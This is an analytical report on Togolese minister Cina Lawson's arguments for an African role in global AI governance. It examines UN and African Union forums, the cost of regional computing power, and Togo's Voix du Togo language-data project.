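# Cina Lawson on Africa's part in global AI governance

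## Who Cina Lawson is and where AI rules are discussed

Cina Lawson is minister of public service efficiency and digital transformation in Togo, a small West African country between Ghana and Benin. She has run Togo's telecommunications or digital ministry, under changing names, since May 2010. Since late 2024 she has written about artificial intelligence (AI) and spoken about it at United Nations, World Bank and World Economic Forum events. She wants African countries to help shape the technology, and to build the data, skills and computing power they would need to do so.

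Lawson studied at Sciences Po in Paris and took a master's degree in public policy at Harvard's Kennedy School. She first worked at the World Bank in Washington, where she supported governments in emerging markets with regulatory reform, according to *H.E. Cina Lawson*, a biography on the website of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies. Before she became responsible for regulating telecoms, she also worked in the industry, first in Paris at Alcatel-Lucent, a maker of telecoms equipment, and then in New York at the phone operator Orange, as manager of corporate strategy and business development.

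Gilbert Houngbo, then prime minister, brought Lawson into government in 2010 as minister of posts and telecommunications. Her title expanded in 2013 to include the digital economy. Her current post dates from a decree of 8 October 2025, according to APA News' *First government of Togo's Fifth Republic unveiled*. Faure Gnassingbé, who was president when she joined the government, now leads it as President of the Council, the top executive post under Togo's 2024 constitution.

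The ITU biography credits her years in office with raising mobile phone penetration from 33% in 2010 to 78% in 2021, and mobile internet penetration from 1% to 74%. The World Economic Forum's *Cina Lawson* gives the same figures in nearly the same words, so the two pages are effectively one official account. Phones and mobile internet spread across most of Africa in that decade, and neither biography separates the effect of her policies from that wider trend. Both also mention Novissi, the 2020 digital cash-aid programme, which she brings up at almost every AI event.

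Two of her international roles relate to AI. According to ITU, she is a co-chair of one of the World Economic Forum's expert groups, the Global Future Council on GovTech and Digital Public Infrastructure, which deals with government technology and shared systems such as digital identity and payments. She also sits on the AI for Good Global Commission, an advisory body that ITU launched in July 2026.

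### The terms of the debate

AI governance means the laws, standards, agreements and institutions that steer how AI is built and used. Much of it is not international. In its press release *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), ITU lists national regulations, technical standards, procurement frameworks and bilateral agreements as places where governance already happens. It adds that countries with advanced AI sectors have shaped most of these frameworks, while the countries most exposed to AI's consequences have had the least say.

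People in this debate call a country in that weaker position a rule-taker, meaning that it must live with rules it had no real part in writing. The term is not Lawson's. A country can become a rule-taker without signing anything. For example, if a ministry buys software that a foreign company designed to meet a foreign law, the ministry also takes on the choices behind that law.

In AI, "compute" means the specialised chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run models. Africa has very little of it. *Open Forum #82 Catalyzing Equitable AI Impact* (2025), the Internet Governance Forum's captions of a June 2025 session, records the UN's technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill saying that the whole continent had fewer than a thousand GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. Tomas Lamanauskas of ITU said Africa had 1.8% of the world's data centres and 17% of its people. Both men were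 speaking from notes or memory and cited no source, so their figures are useful mainly as orders of magnitude.

Digital sovereignty is a state's ability to decide how the data and digital systems it depends on are stored, used and controlled. At the Lomé Peace and Security Forum, which Togo's government organised with the UN Development Programme, Lawson said Africa should collect, protect and share data and innovate with AI "without ever surrendering digital sovereignty", according to Zawya's *Africa's AI dilemma fuels demand for a continental watchdog*. Digital sovereignty is a matter of degree. A government may keep its citizens' records on a server in its own capital and still depend on a foreign firm for the software, chips and repairs. Data governance is narrower and covers the rules on who may collect, see, share and use data, and for what purpose.

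### Where governments talk about AI

None of the international meetings where Lawson has spoken about AI can make rules that bind states. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN body that comes closest to a world forum on the subject, cannot either.

The Dialogue goes back to 2023, when UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened an advisory body on AI. The body found that international cooperation was growing but that countries of the Global South were missing from it, according to Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans*. It recommended a scientific panel to assess the evidence and a recurring policy dialogue to draw on it. In September 2024, UN member states agreed to create the Dialogue as part of the Global Digital Compact, a wider agreement on technology. The General Assembly settled the terms in resolution A/RES/79/325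 in August 2025, and its president launched the Dialogue in New York that September, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*.

The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The scientific panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. In a preliminary report published the week before the session, the panel warned that current safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities. The next session is due in New York in May 2027.

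During the preparations, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions, and ITU reported that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. Lawson, who opens with infrastructure and training, therefore shares her priorities with many governments but with fewer of the researchers and campaigners who make up much of the remaining attendance.

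The Dialogue has no mandate to make binding decisions, as the policy institute Research ICT Africa points out. It can set an agenda, develop shared norms and might lead to UN resolutions, but it doesn't change the European Union's AI Act, the sectoral guidelines of the United States or China's state-led model. ITU therefore goes too far when it claims in its press release that the forum "corrects that imbalance" between the countries that write the rules and those that live under them because every government takes part on equal terms. The institute sees the main opportunity in the Dialogue's task of making different national rules work together. African delegations could use it if they came with one position and insisted on the African Union's strategy as the reference point. Without a common framework, the institute expects African states to go on negotiating one by one with much larger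 regulatory blocs.

The Internet Governance Forum is older and looser. According to Reimann's *Which path forward at the crossroads of global internet governance?* (2025), it dates from 2006 and puts governments, companies, technical experts and civil society on an equal footing. The Datasphere Initiative notes that it does not produce negotiated outcomes; people go there to test ideas and find allies. The 2025 edition met in Lillestrøm, just outside Oslo, and had 262 sessions, according to Digital Watch's *Closing Ceremony* (2025). Lawson spoke in one that Indian officials had planned as a rehearsal for their own AI summit.

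That summit belongs to a series that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Heads of state and ministers meet at these summits, and company leaders also attend. Bletchley, Seoul and Paris each ended in political declarations, not treaties. Henri Verdier, the French ambassador who moderated the Lillestrøm session, said that the first summit dealt with risk and that Paris gave more time to innovation, governance and the environment. He expected New Delhi to turn to development. New Delhi was the first summit of the series held in the Global South, and Lawson shared a half-hour ministerial panel there with colleagues from Indonesia and Egypt.

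The World Bank and two South Korean ministries organised a separate summit on AI and digital technology, also in Seoul, in October 2026. Its main concern was jobs, since 1.2 billion young people in developing countries will reach working age within 10 to 15 years, according to allAfrica's *Togo* (2026), a reprint from the Lomé outlet Togonews. A World Bank conference makes no law, but the Bank, unlike the other hosts, lends money, and loan conditions can shape a country's digital systems more directly than a communiqué does. The Bank supports the Togolese project that is meant to bring fast internet to schools, health centres and local government offices.

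The World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos is among the places furthest from law-making where AI rules are discussed. The Forum is a private organisation, and its meeting gives ministers access to investors, technology firms and other ministers.

### The African Union's strategy and the Africa Declaration

African governments have also set out what they want in a Continental AI Strategy, which their communications ministers endorsed in June 2024, according to the African Union's *African Ministers Adopt Landmark Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, African Digital Compact* (2024). The Union's Executive Council, where member states' foreign ministers normally sit, adopted the strategy in Accra on 18 and 19 July.

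The French text of the African Union's AI strategy, *Stratégie Continentale sur l’Intelligence Artificielle* (2024), sets out five areas of work: using AI's benefits, dealing with its risks, building capacity, cooperating within Africa and beyond it, and raising investment. It divides these into fifteen lines of action, the fourteenth of which is a more active African part in global AI governance. Most of the others concern what African governments would do at home or with each other, such as regulating AI, using it in public services, supporting start-ups, assembling datasets and training people. Much of this work is meant to give African countries something to contribute internationally.

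In the document, the Union also asks its Commission for a five-year implementation plan, African-led research on AI's risks and a yearly conference on AI safety and security. It asks member states to write national strategies and treat AI as a national priority. It uses the verb "exhorte" (urges) throughout, so a government that does nothing breaks no law.

The Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence followed on 4 April 2025, at a summit in Kigali, Rwanda, and its wording is firmer. In the text reproduced in AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the signatories commit to a framework for open African datasets, "distributed sovereign compute infrastructure" in every region of the continent and an "Africa-first" approach to buying AI. They endorse an Africa AI Council and an African scientific panel, and announce a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, to be raised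 from public, private and philanthropic sources.

The text does not include anyone's share of that sum, a date for the fund or any of the data centres, or a procedure for dealing with a signatory who fails to deliver. The number of signatories is uncertain. The posted list has 52 states, including Togo but not Tanzania or the Democratic Republic of the Congo, while IT-Online reported that 49 members of the African Union had endorsed the declaration. On either count, nearly the whole continent endorsed the same aims, which is, at least on paper, the coordinated position that Research ICT Africa asks for.

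### What Lawson has said, and in what form it survives

The records of Lawson's remarks vary considerably in quality. The safest source is her own article, *The AI revolution is at home in Africa* (Lawson, 2024), because she put her name to the wording. Gulf Times printed it in December 2024, and the magazine The Asset ran what looks like the end of the same piece, in which Lawson appeals to the international community for investment.

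The transcripts from Lillestrøm and New Delhi both have garbled passages, and the Lillestrøm captions carry a warning that they are not an authoritative record. For New Delhi, Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion* (2026) includes both a transcript and a summary, and the transcript is more reliable. Lawson told the panel that the African Union's position was to use AI in real-life cases, but the summary misreports this as a remark about the Union's "strategic position".

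The sources for other occasions are press reports, which contain only what a reporter selected. *Togo Leverages Artificial Intelligence to Map Poverty and Deliver Support* (Tih, 2025) covers her Davos panel, and *Togo Outlines AI Strategy Centered on Education and Regional Data Governance* (Dossavi, 2025) quotes from her speech at a regional summit in Cotonou, Benin.

Her appearance at the World Bank's Seoul summit is the most poorly documented. *Togo / Le programme Novissi vanté en Corée du Sud* (NK, 2026) dates it to 21 October and lists four Togolese projects she presented, but the article's main purpose is to ridicule her for praising Novissi. The Togonews preview of the day before had already listed the same four projects in much the same terms. The friendlier account, allAfrica's *De Lomé à Séoul, un mois d'octobre décisif pour le numérique togolais* (2026), is sponsored content. None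 of the three quotes a sentence she spoke in Seoul.

| Date | Occasion | Main point | Form of record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 December 2024 | Article in Gulf Times | Poorer countries need partnerships and infrastructure to gain from AI | Own article, Lawson |
| January 2025 | World Economic Forum, Davos | Togo uses AI to map poverty and direct aid | Press report, Tih |
| 24 June 2025 | Internet Governance Forum, Lillestrøm | Infrastructure, skills and datasets hold Africa back | Transcript, Internet Governance Forum |
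| Undated, after 8 October 2025 | Lomé Peace and Security Forum | Africa should use its data and keep its digital sovereignty | Press report, Zawya |
| 17–18 November 2025 | Regional digital summit, Cotonou | West Africa should share an AI data centre and align its data rules | Press report, Dossavi |
| 19 February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | AI succeeds if every Togolese can reach any public service by phone | Transcript, Digital Watch |
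| 21 October 2026 | World Bank summit, Seoul | Presents four Togolese digital projects | Press reports, NK and allAfrica |

None of these occasions was an African Union meeting. Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, chairperson of the African Union Commission, spoke at the Kigali summit. Future Media News (2025) named Togo's Gnassingbé, not Lawson, among the leaders on stage there.

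## Her case for an African part in making AI rules

In Lillestrøm in June 2025, Lawson gave her fullest recorded answer to why Africa should take part in the AI debate. Verdier had given each panellist two minutes to name the main barrier to fair use of AI, and Lawson named infrastructure, skills and datasets. She then said that people left out of the conversation "won't exist in the future", according to the captions of the Internet Governance Forum's *Open Forum #82 Catalyzing Equitable AI Impact The Role of International Cooperation* (2025). She imagined a visitor from another planet arriving in twenty years and consulting AI systems that by then hold all human knowledge. The visitor would conclude that any people missing from the data had never existed.

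Taken literally, this argument is about data rather than rules. A foreign company could address it by collecting enough text and speech in Togolese languages, without consulting any Togolese officials.

When Verdier came back to her, Lawson's practical proposals had the same emphasis. She wanted funding for research on the continent, joint programmes between researchers, computing infrastructure shared by several countries, training that doesn't require sending people abroad, and AI systems in local languages. She also backed an idea from Sharad Sharma, founder of the Indian technology think tank iSPIRT, for public infrastructure through which countries and companies could share data while keeping control of it. Several times she looked to India, as host of the next summit, to put all this on the agenda. She put "participation" first in her closing list of keywords, and most of the participation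 she described was in building AI. She did not ask for seats on standards committees, a vote in any body or a treaty.

### What the other panellists offered

The replies were mostly invitations. Gill pointed to the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue the UN was then preparing, and to a coming report on how governments and donors could invest in compute and data. Lamanauskas described an ITU coalition that aimed to train 10,000 people in AI skills by the end of the year. Audrey Plonk of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, asked everyone to join the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group that works from the OECD's AI principles. Abhishek Agarwal, speaking for the Indian hosts, wanted a shared repository so that one country could use another's farming or health tools. Nobody offered money for the research programmes or the shared infrastructure.

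Andrea Jacobs, who handles AI policy for Antigua and Barbuda, made the case about rules more directly than Lawson did. She said her country will be a consumer of AI for some time, and that consumers have a stake in how others build and govern it. She wanted the Global South to use its "collective strength" to press for accountable rules. Sharma was more pessimistic, and thought internet governance had failed for ten to fifteen years because social media had shifted power from citizens to states and from consumers to providers. He said that if governments took the same approach to AI, they would end up with a talking shop.

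In New Delhi in February 2026, Lawson again spoke for Togo and stayed close to her Lillestrøm themes. The moderator, Debjani Ghosh, asked her whether the biggest obstacle was data, infrastructure, regulation or geopolitics. Lawson said it was a combination, then talked about infrastructure, officials who don't know what AI can do, and languages, while Indonesia's vice minister, Nizar Patria, discussed geopolitics and the dominance of large platforms. She came closest to discussing rules in her last answer, when she said the panel had forgotten standards and platforms for data exchange. These would be "extremely crucial in our relationship with the global north", according to the Digital Watch transcript. She did not say which standards she meant or who should write them.

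### Togo at the UN Dialogue in July 2026

Lawson was on the speakers' list for a session on AI divides at the first UN Global Dialogue, on 6 July 2026. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Bridging AI divides* (2026), the chair called her name, saw that she was not in the room and moved on to Guatemala. Nobody else spoke for Togo in that session. The transcript gives no reason for her absence, and it is hard to conclude much from it, because speakers from Belarus, Amazon's cloud business and Côte d'Ivoire also failed to answer when the chairs called them. Côte d'Ivoire's minister appeared in the plenary the next day.

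The transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* shows that ministers from eleven African countries spoke in that plenary, but none from Togo. The chairs ran out of time and apologised to the delegations still waiting. Governments could also send statements by email, so Togo's silence in these two sessions does not mean it had no position.

In the session that Lawson missed, Pakistan's technology minister described the divide as unequal power to shape rules, standards and infrastructure, and warned that most nations could end up as permanent "rule takers".

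### The argument, premise by premise

The full case for an African part in rule-making needs four premises, and Lawson supplies only some of them:

1. AI built abroad already affects Africans. Lawson states part of this when she says that AI works in French or English and not in Togo's languages.
2. The people who build and regulate AI have other priorities. She implies it by insisting that AI "has to work for us". Jacobs says it outright.
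3. Taking part changes the outcome. Lawson assumes this and does not argue for it.
4. Small states gain weight by acting together. She asks for alliances to fund research and share infrastructure, but the claim about bargaining power is Jacobs's.

There is plenty of testimony that foreign AI already affects Africans, but little measurement. Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme told the Geneva session that AI was entering countries through procurement and vendors faster than institutions could adapt. Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* summarises an African roundtable where panellists pointed to the extraction of data without local benefit, and to disinformation aimed at elections and at women in politics. AI can also affect people who never go online. This matters because many Africans hardly use the technology; Jane Munga (2026), in *Another Commission for Global AI Governance*,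 cites ITU statistics that put internet use on the continent at 36%. Raman Jit Singh Chima of the Association for Progressive Communications, a network of civil society groups, told the Geneva plenary that companies may still collect the data of unconnected people, who have no way to object, and try out AI systems on them.

The evidence also supports the claim about priorities fairly well. A speaker from the UN's forum on indigenous issues, drawing on the scientific panel's report, said that about 1,000 of the world's 7,000 languages have the groundwork needed to be meaningfully included in AI systems. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, reported that countries in the poorer half of the income scale attract 10% of investment in strategic sectors such as AI and chips, half their share in other industries. On regulators, Malawi's minister complained that countries like his lack scale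 but still have to meet the same high standards as everyone else.

However, different priorities are not necessarily hostile. Britain told the plenary that it was helping to build AI tools in more than 40 African languages. Mariagrazia Squicciarini of UNESCO argued in Lillestrøm that models trained on narrow data perform worse, which gives companies a commercial reason to include more people. That reason is weaker where a language has few speakers or its speakers have little money.

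The interests of African governments can also differ from those of their citizens. Munga's list of growing harms includes states using technology to track down their critics. Giving a minister from such a state a part in making the rules does nothing for those critics and may hurt them. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said more generally in Geneva that inclusion cannot stop at the level of states, and that affected people need a way to get their views to the institutions that hold power.

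### Does taking part change anything?

Most of her argument rests on the premise that participation changes outcomes, which is the premise with the least evidence. At the opening of the Dialogue, Guterres announced that every country now had a seat, and he also said that most nations had had no say in decisions that will shape their futures. Ambassador López of El Salvador, who co-chaired the Dialogue with Estonia's ambassador, spoke before him and was more cautious. According to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, she said that effective participation takes skills, infrastructure, finance and institutions as well as presence in the room. Ireland's minister, Niamh Smyth, said that countries with less AI infrastructure often have less influence over how others govern the technology, even when it affects their people heavily. Jaan Tallinn of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns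 on the risks of advanced AI, told the plenary that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable systems or to have a real say in governing them.

If they are right, Lawson is sensible to start with engineers, data and electricity, and what she requested in Lillestrøm would help in gaining a voice later. But capacity does not automatically bring influence. A speaker from a Philippine organisation that has trained over 400,000 people told the Geneva session that communities like those were still absent when others wrote standards and data rules. She asked for a formal seat for them, which Lawson has not done in either of her summit appearances.

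Technical standards offer the best evidence that a small country can influence AI rules. They are voluntary, but governments build regulations on them and companies design products around them. Gilles Thonet of the International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes such standards, told the session that its members decide by consensus and that each country has an equal seat, whatever the size of its AI industry. More than a third of the countries on the AI committee it runs with the International Organization for Standardization are developing economies. But that figure doesn't show whose proposals survive the drafting, and a country that can't spare an engineer to follow the work for years can make only limited use of its equal seat.

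African states have also launched initiatives. Senegal's minister told the plenary that Kenya and Saudi Arabia had started a global network for building AI capacity, which now includes centres in several African countries. The recurring themes in the co-chairs' summary of the Dialogue, as CADE describes it, include AI divides, capacity and infrastructure, the themes that African ministers pressed. Attendance can therefore influence an agenda and lead to a programme. These examples do not show that an African delegation changed a rule that an AI company then had to follow.

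Acting together should help because a company that can ignore the rules of a market the size of Togo's would find it harder to ignore one set of rules for most of a continent. Rwanda's minister, Paula Ingabire, made a related point about African start-ups, which struggle to expand when every market has its own rules. But turning agreement into action is difficult. Munga says the $60 billion fund in the Africa Declaration has yet to take off. Somalia's minister doubted that even a regional bloc could govern AI effectively alone, which is an argument for global talks but also a limit on what African unity can achieve.

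### Too many forums, too few officials

An African government that accepts this case and decides to take part must then choose where. In July 2026 the Global Dialogue, the scientific panel, the UN's long-running forum on the information society and the AI for Good Global Commission all met in Geneva, with similar agendas. Brazil's technology ambassador, Eugênio Vargas Garcia, complained that the summit series that began at Bletchley had no connection with the Dialogue. Small ministries, unlike rich countries, cannot send someone to every meeting, and the people they send are often the same people who should be drafting policy at home. Lamanauskas, who joined the Lillestrøm session online from Geneva, said that around 55% of countries had no AI policy or strategy and 85% had no AI regulation. Lawson said in New Delhi that her own ministry had a data science team of 25 people to help other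 ministries.

Governments can respond by pooling the work. Uganda's minister aligned his country with the African Group's statement, and Lesotho's deputy minister chairs a group of experts that advises the African Union on communications. Pooling saves staff, but it limits countries to positions that every member can accept.

Another reply is that a forum without binding power can still set agendas, as Research ICT Africa says of the Dialogue. Countries also sometimes act on non-binding agreements. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics is not binding, but about 80 countries have finished or begun its assessments of how ready they are to put such principles into practice. Those assessments do not show whether companies have changed how they build their systems.

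African participants at a governance meeting in Geneva in July 2025 said inclusion was "not optional but existential", according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Lawson had made a very similar remark about existing or not existing a few weeks earlier. This view explains why a government might want to attend a meeting even when it is unlikely to have influence, but it doesn't help a government with only one available official choose among four overlapping meetings.

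### The AI for Good Global Commission

Lawson is a member of one of these bodies, the AI for Good Global Commission. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda co-chairs the commission, which has forty members from government, business and international organisations. They include the digital ministers of Namibia and Nigeria and the African Union's commissioner for infrastructure and energy. Munga says Africa has the largest contingent of policymakers on the commission. The African phone company MTN is also a member, as are Vodafone and Orange, which have large operations on the continent.

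The Commission's powers are modest. According to the AI for Good Global Commission's *About the Commission*, members meet once a year, examine how people, data and AI systems work together, and issue "calls to action", which are short statements of shared priorities with initiatives attached. Its three areas of work are trust, access and impact. Access means closing gaps in infrastructure and skills, particularly in developing countries, and so covers much of what Lawson asked for in Lillestrøm. Under trust, members are to consider how much intervention responsible AI requires and who should intervene. This is the closest the Commission comes to making rules, and its corporate members have a commercial interest in how these questions are answered.

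Munga, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former adviser to Kenya's government, asks what the Commission can deliver that the other bodies cannot. She is hopeful about its membership because African members could coordinate around the continent's existing strategies and the companies could help raise private money for infrastructure. The African Development Bank estimates Africa's annual infrastructure shortfall at $68 billion to $100 billion. Munga also wants the Commission to turn the UN scientific panel's yearly findings into practical responses.

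Her warning is based on the record of its predecessor, the Broadband Commission for Sustainable Development. Over fifteen years, the commission issued more than seventy policy recommendations and helped start Giga, a UNICEF and ITU project to connect schools. When it concluded in 2025, it had missed several of its more ambitious targets, including getting everyone online. Munga concludes that raising an issue does not by itself close a gap.

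The comparison is fair, within limits. The Broadband Commission could not lay cables or set prices, and nobody can say how many Africans would be online today without it. But Lawson mainly asks for things that cost money, and a body that only convenes and advocates is poorly placed to provide them unless its corporate members invest. Its pace is also a problem, because Lawson and her fellow commissioners are due to meet once a year, while Tallinn told the Geneva plenary that AI was already changing every quarter and would soon change every month.

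## Local data and shared computing power

Computing power is the most expensive thing Lawson asks for, and she made her firmest statement about it in Cotonou in November 2025. "No country will fund an AI data center alone," she said of West Africa, according to Dossavi. She wanted the region's governments to create a shared cluster, a large set of AI chips that work together on the same job. The summit programme, in the World Bank's *High Level Summit on Digital Transformation in Western and Central Africa* (2025), lists her on a panel about AI capacity with Nigeria's digital minister and a World Bank vice president.

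She also asked for common rules on data, because West Africa has no single standard for sharing it. Togo aims to digitise all its ministries by about May 2027, eighteen months after the speech. This will produce many records that need rules on access and use. The two requests depend on each other. If Togo's health records were stored on a computer in Benin, the two governments would have to agree whose privacy law applied, which officials could demand access and who would be responsible for a leak. Without such an agreement, a careful ministry would keep its sensitive records in its own country.

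### What the Cotonou Declaration commits states to

The region's digital ministers adopted the Cotonou Declaration on the second day of the summit, published in full in the World Bank's *Regional Summit on Digital Transformation in Western and Central Africa* (2025). They committed to developing regional capacity in computing power, cloud services and data management. By 2028 they want regional data centres to host at least 40% of critical government data, three regional centres of excellence in AI to be fully operational, and at least ten countries to run AI programmes in priority sectors. They also promise harmonised frameworks for data governance, cybersecurity and AI by then, which is close to what Lawson asked for.

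The promise on computing is much looser. The Declaration specifies no shared cluster, site or funding amount. States could meet the 40% target with ordinary data centres, since storing records does not require AI chips. Togo already has a new data centre of this kind, supported by the World Bank. The ministers "will work to establish" a regional financing facility to pay for the rest, but leave the details to a later roadmap. They plan a dashboard, a yearly forum and an annual report to track progress, but no penalty for states that fall behind.

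Regional blocs are supposed to lead the work on common rules. That will be awkward, because Burkina Faso and Niger, which both adopted the Declaration, left the main West African bloc, ECOWAS, in January 2025.

### What an AI data centre would cost Togo

Spending plans in Ghana, Togo's western neighbour, give a recent indication of the cost. Ghana's digital minister, Samuel George, who was also on the Cotonou programme, said in October 2026 that $250 million would go to AI infrastructure and computing capacity, according to Ghanamma's *Sam George outlines $270m AI investment in Ghana* (2026). The country's 2027 budget, which followed in November, proposes a combined $300 million over two years for a National AI Centre and better rural mobile networks, as B&FT's *Africa is building its digital backbone* (2026) reports.

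If Ghana builds the centre with its own money, Lawson's statement will be wrong as it stands. But Ghana has a much larger economy than Togo, and it has not built any of the centre yet. George expects the first phase within two years, and the government was still working on procurement in October, according to Ghanamma's *Phase I of Ghana’s AI data centre to be completed* (2026).

Togo's National Assembly approved a 2027 budget of 2,684.1 billion CFA francs at first reading on 26 November 2026, allAfrica reports. The October draft set aside 490 billion of that for investment. At an assumed rate of 570 francs to the dollar, the budget is about $4.7 billion and the investment part about $860 million.

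| Option for Togo | Cost in CFA francs | Share of 2027 budget | Share of planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $250 million centre, alone | 142.5 billion | 5.3% | 29% |
| A $25 million centre, alone | 14.3 billion | 0.5% | 3% |
| One-fourteenth of a $250 million centre | 10.2 billion | 0.4% | 2% |

The $25 million centre is hypothetical, priced at a tenth of Ghana's. The last row divides the cost equally among the fourteen states that African Wireless Communications' *African countries commit to halving internet costs by 2028* (2025) lists as adopters of the Declaration. None of the rows includes electricity, engineers' salaries or replacement chips.

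Togo could hardly pay for a centre on Ghana's scale. The centre would take more than a quarter of the government's annual investment, in a budget that puts security, basic social services and economic transformation first. Borrowing the money would also be difficult, because the finance minister has promised to bring the deficit back to 3% of GDP, the norm in Togo's monetary union. PlaneteAfrique's *L’Assemblée nationale adopte en 1re lecture le projet de loi de finances* (2026) puts the revised 2026 deficit at 247.6 billion francs, or 3.4% of GDP. That implies a GDP of about 7,300 billion francs, and the centre would cost roughly 2% of it.

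Togo could afford the small centre, however. It added 96.4 billion francs in project loans to its 2026 budget, nearly seven times the centre's price, mainly for farm machinery and digital projects. Lawson's claim is therefore fair if Togo wants a centre on Ghana's scale, but exaggerated for a more modest one.

Sharing also saves less than it appears to. A country that pays a fourteenth of the bill gets, on average, a fourteenth of the machine's time, and for about $7 million more Togo could own the small cluster outright. But sharing would let each country use the whole machine for a few days, which big training jobs need, and the countries would split the cost of the building, the power connection and the staff. They would have to agree on who hosts the machine and whose work goes first.

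### The 2024 article and the Togo Data Lab

Lawson had made the broader case for infrastructure eleven months before Cotonou, in an opinion article for Project Syndicate. She began with a forecast that low- and middle-income countries will capture just 10% of the economic growth that AI generates, but gave no source or end date. The World Bank's low- and middle-income group included China and India when she wrote, so either the forecast covers a narrower group or it implies that two countries that build and use a great deal of AI will gain very little from it. The figure conveys her worry but is too vague for a government to use in deciding how much to invest.

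She then argued that the people who could gain most from advanced technology will remain unable to use it without reliable electricity and broadband. The evidence clearly supports her on electricity. Munga cites World Bank estimates that only 53% of people in sub-Saharan Africa have access to it.

According to the World Bank, about 40% of people in West and Central Africa use the internet, and around 70% of the rest live in areas with broadband coverage. So some 42% of the population has coverage but doesn't use the internet. More cables and masts will do little for people who can't afford data or a phone, or who find nothing online in a language they speak.

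The article also introduced the Togo Data Lab, a joint project of Lawson's ministry and the Center for Effective Global Action at the University of California, Berkeley. The plan was to train Togolese data scientists who would then work with foreign experts on government problems. The Lab's first focus was agriculture, which employs two-thirds of Togo's people. In the first year, staff were to learn to measure crop yields with Mosaiks, a machine-learning tool for satellite images.

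Mosaiks only has to convert each image into a list of numbers once. An analyst can then match those numbers with measurements from the ground, such as harvests from a sample of fields, and use the pattern to estimate yields elsewhere. The same numbers can be used to estimate forest cover or electrification, and Lawson liked the tool because a single investment can be used to answer many questions. Mosaiks also needs far less computing power than training a large model, so the Lab's first project is useful AI that does not have to wait for a regional cluster.

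### Voix du Togo from recording to public service

Lawson's largest project on local data is Voix du Togo ("Voices of Togo"). Large language models don't support 98% of Africa's roughly 2,000 languages, according to *Africa's AI challenge* (Barker, 2026). Togo announced the project at the AI for Good summit in Geneva in July 2026 and launched it on 2 October. Togo AI Lab, a government team, runs it with Umbaji, a Togolese company, and Zindi, an African platform where data scientists compete to build models. The UN Development Programme supports the pilot.

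Collection is mostly online. Contributors open an account with a phone number, list the languages they know and earn money by reading texts aloud, transcribing recordings and translating. Field agents go to places where phones and internet are rare. The pilot covers Ewe, Kabiye and Moba and relies on 500 speakers, according to AfriqueITNews' *Le Togo lance « Voix du Togo » pour entraîner l’IA* (2026). If 500 is the total for all three languages, each person must supply about 18 minutes of usable speech.

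Contributors then check one another's work, and linguists and the language communities validate the results. The target for each of 50 languages is 50 hours of validated speech and 6,000 pairs of translated sentences, or 2,500 hours and 300,000 pairs in total.

The data will feed four competitions on Zindi, with $40,000 in prizes. Entrants will build open-source models that recognise speech, generate speech or translate text. Finally, the ministry plans to put these models into public services. A patient could describe symptoms in Moba to a nurse who speaks only French, and someone who can't read could apply for a document by voice. The plan also includes automatic translation of complaints and witness statements into French. The announcements set no minimum accuracy for models used in these services, although a mistranslated symptom or witness statement could do serious harm.

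Togo's target is ordinary for each language, but the number of languages makes it difficult. Senegal recently released 210 hours of speech in Wolof, Pulaar and Serer, an average of 70 hours each, according to allAfrica's *Sénégal* (2026). In *Eyaa-Tom 26, Yodi-Mantissa and Lom Bench*, Bakoubolo, Essuman and colleagues added 30.9 hours of recordings in ten Togolese languages to their collection and drew another 46.6 hours from Mozilla's volunteer project Common Voice. Togo wants more than thirty times that total. Its chosen partner, Umbaji, does have experience, since several of these researchers work there, according to their earlier paper *YodiV3* (2025).

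The programme lasts three years, but its first phase takes only seven months, starting with the one-month pilot. For the other 47 languages to reach their targets in that phase, the teams must validate about 390 hours of speech a month, compared with 150 in the pilot.

Some of the languages also have no alphabet, and the organisers hope to write them down for the first time. Before anyone can read a text aloud or transcribe a recording in these languages, their speakers must agree on a spelling, and that may be harder than recording the 50 hours.

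Lawson said in July that the government regards language models as "essential public infrastructure for the digital age", in a statement that allAfrica published in French. The comparison is reasonable, though she did not develop it. Once the state has paid for a model that no company would find profitable, a clinic, a court and a start-up can all use it at little extra cost, much as they share a road. Models also need upkeep, as roads do, but the only amount given in the July announcement was for the prizes.

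She also called the planned tools "sovereign". That sovereignty will be limited, because the models will be open source and any foreign company will be able to download them and build on them. This would suit her argument in Lillestrøm about peoples missing from the data, but it gives Togo no control over what others do with its languages.

Little is known about progress since the launch. The pilot should have ended in early November 2026, but a sponsored article published on allAfrica on 7 November only repeats the schedule, with the competitions still to come, and gives no count of hours, sentences or contributors. Togo may be able to share some of the work with other countries. tech.africa's *Five African governments back African-language AI push* reports that in July Togo joined Benin, Kenya, Namibia and Nigeria in ATLAS Umoja AI, which aims to pool African-language datasets and expertise.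 Ewe is also spoken in Ghana and Benin, so some recordings could serve more than one country.

### Dependence, electricity and the cheaper options

A cluster in Lomé or Cotonou would still run on foreign chips, and exporting countries can restrict their sale. Much of the money would probably also come from abroad, on worse terms than before. Togo's revised 2026 budget has 39 billion francs less in project grants and 96 billion more in project loans, according to PlaneteAfrique, so the country will have to repay more of the support it receives.

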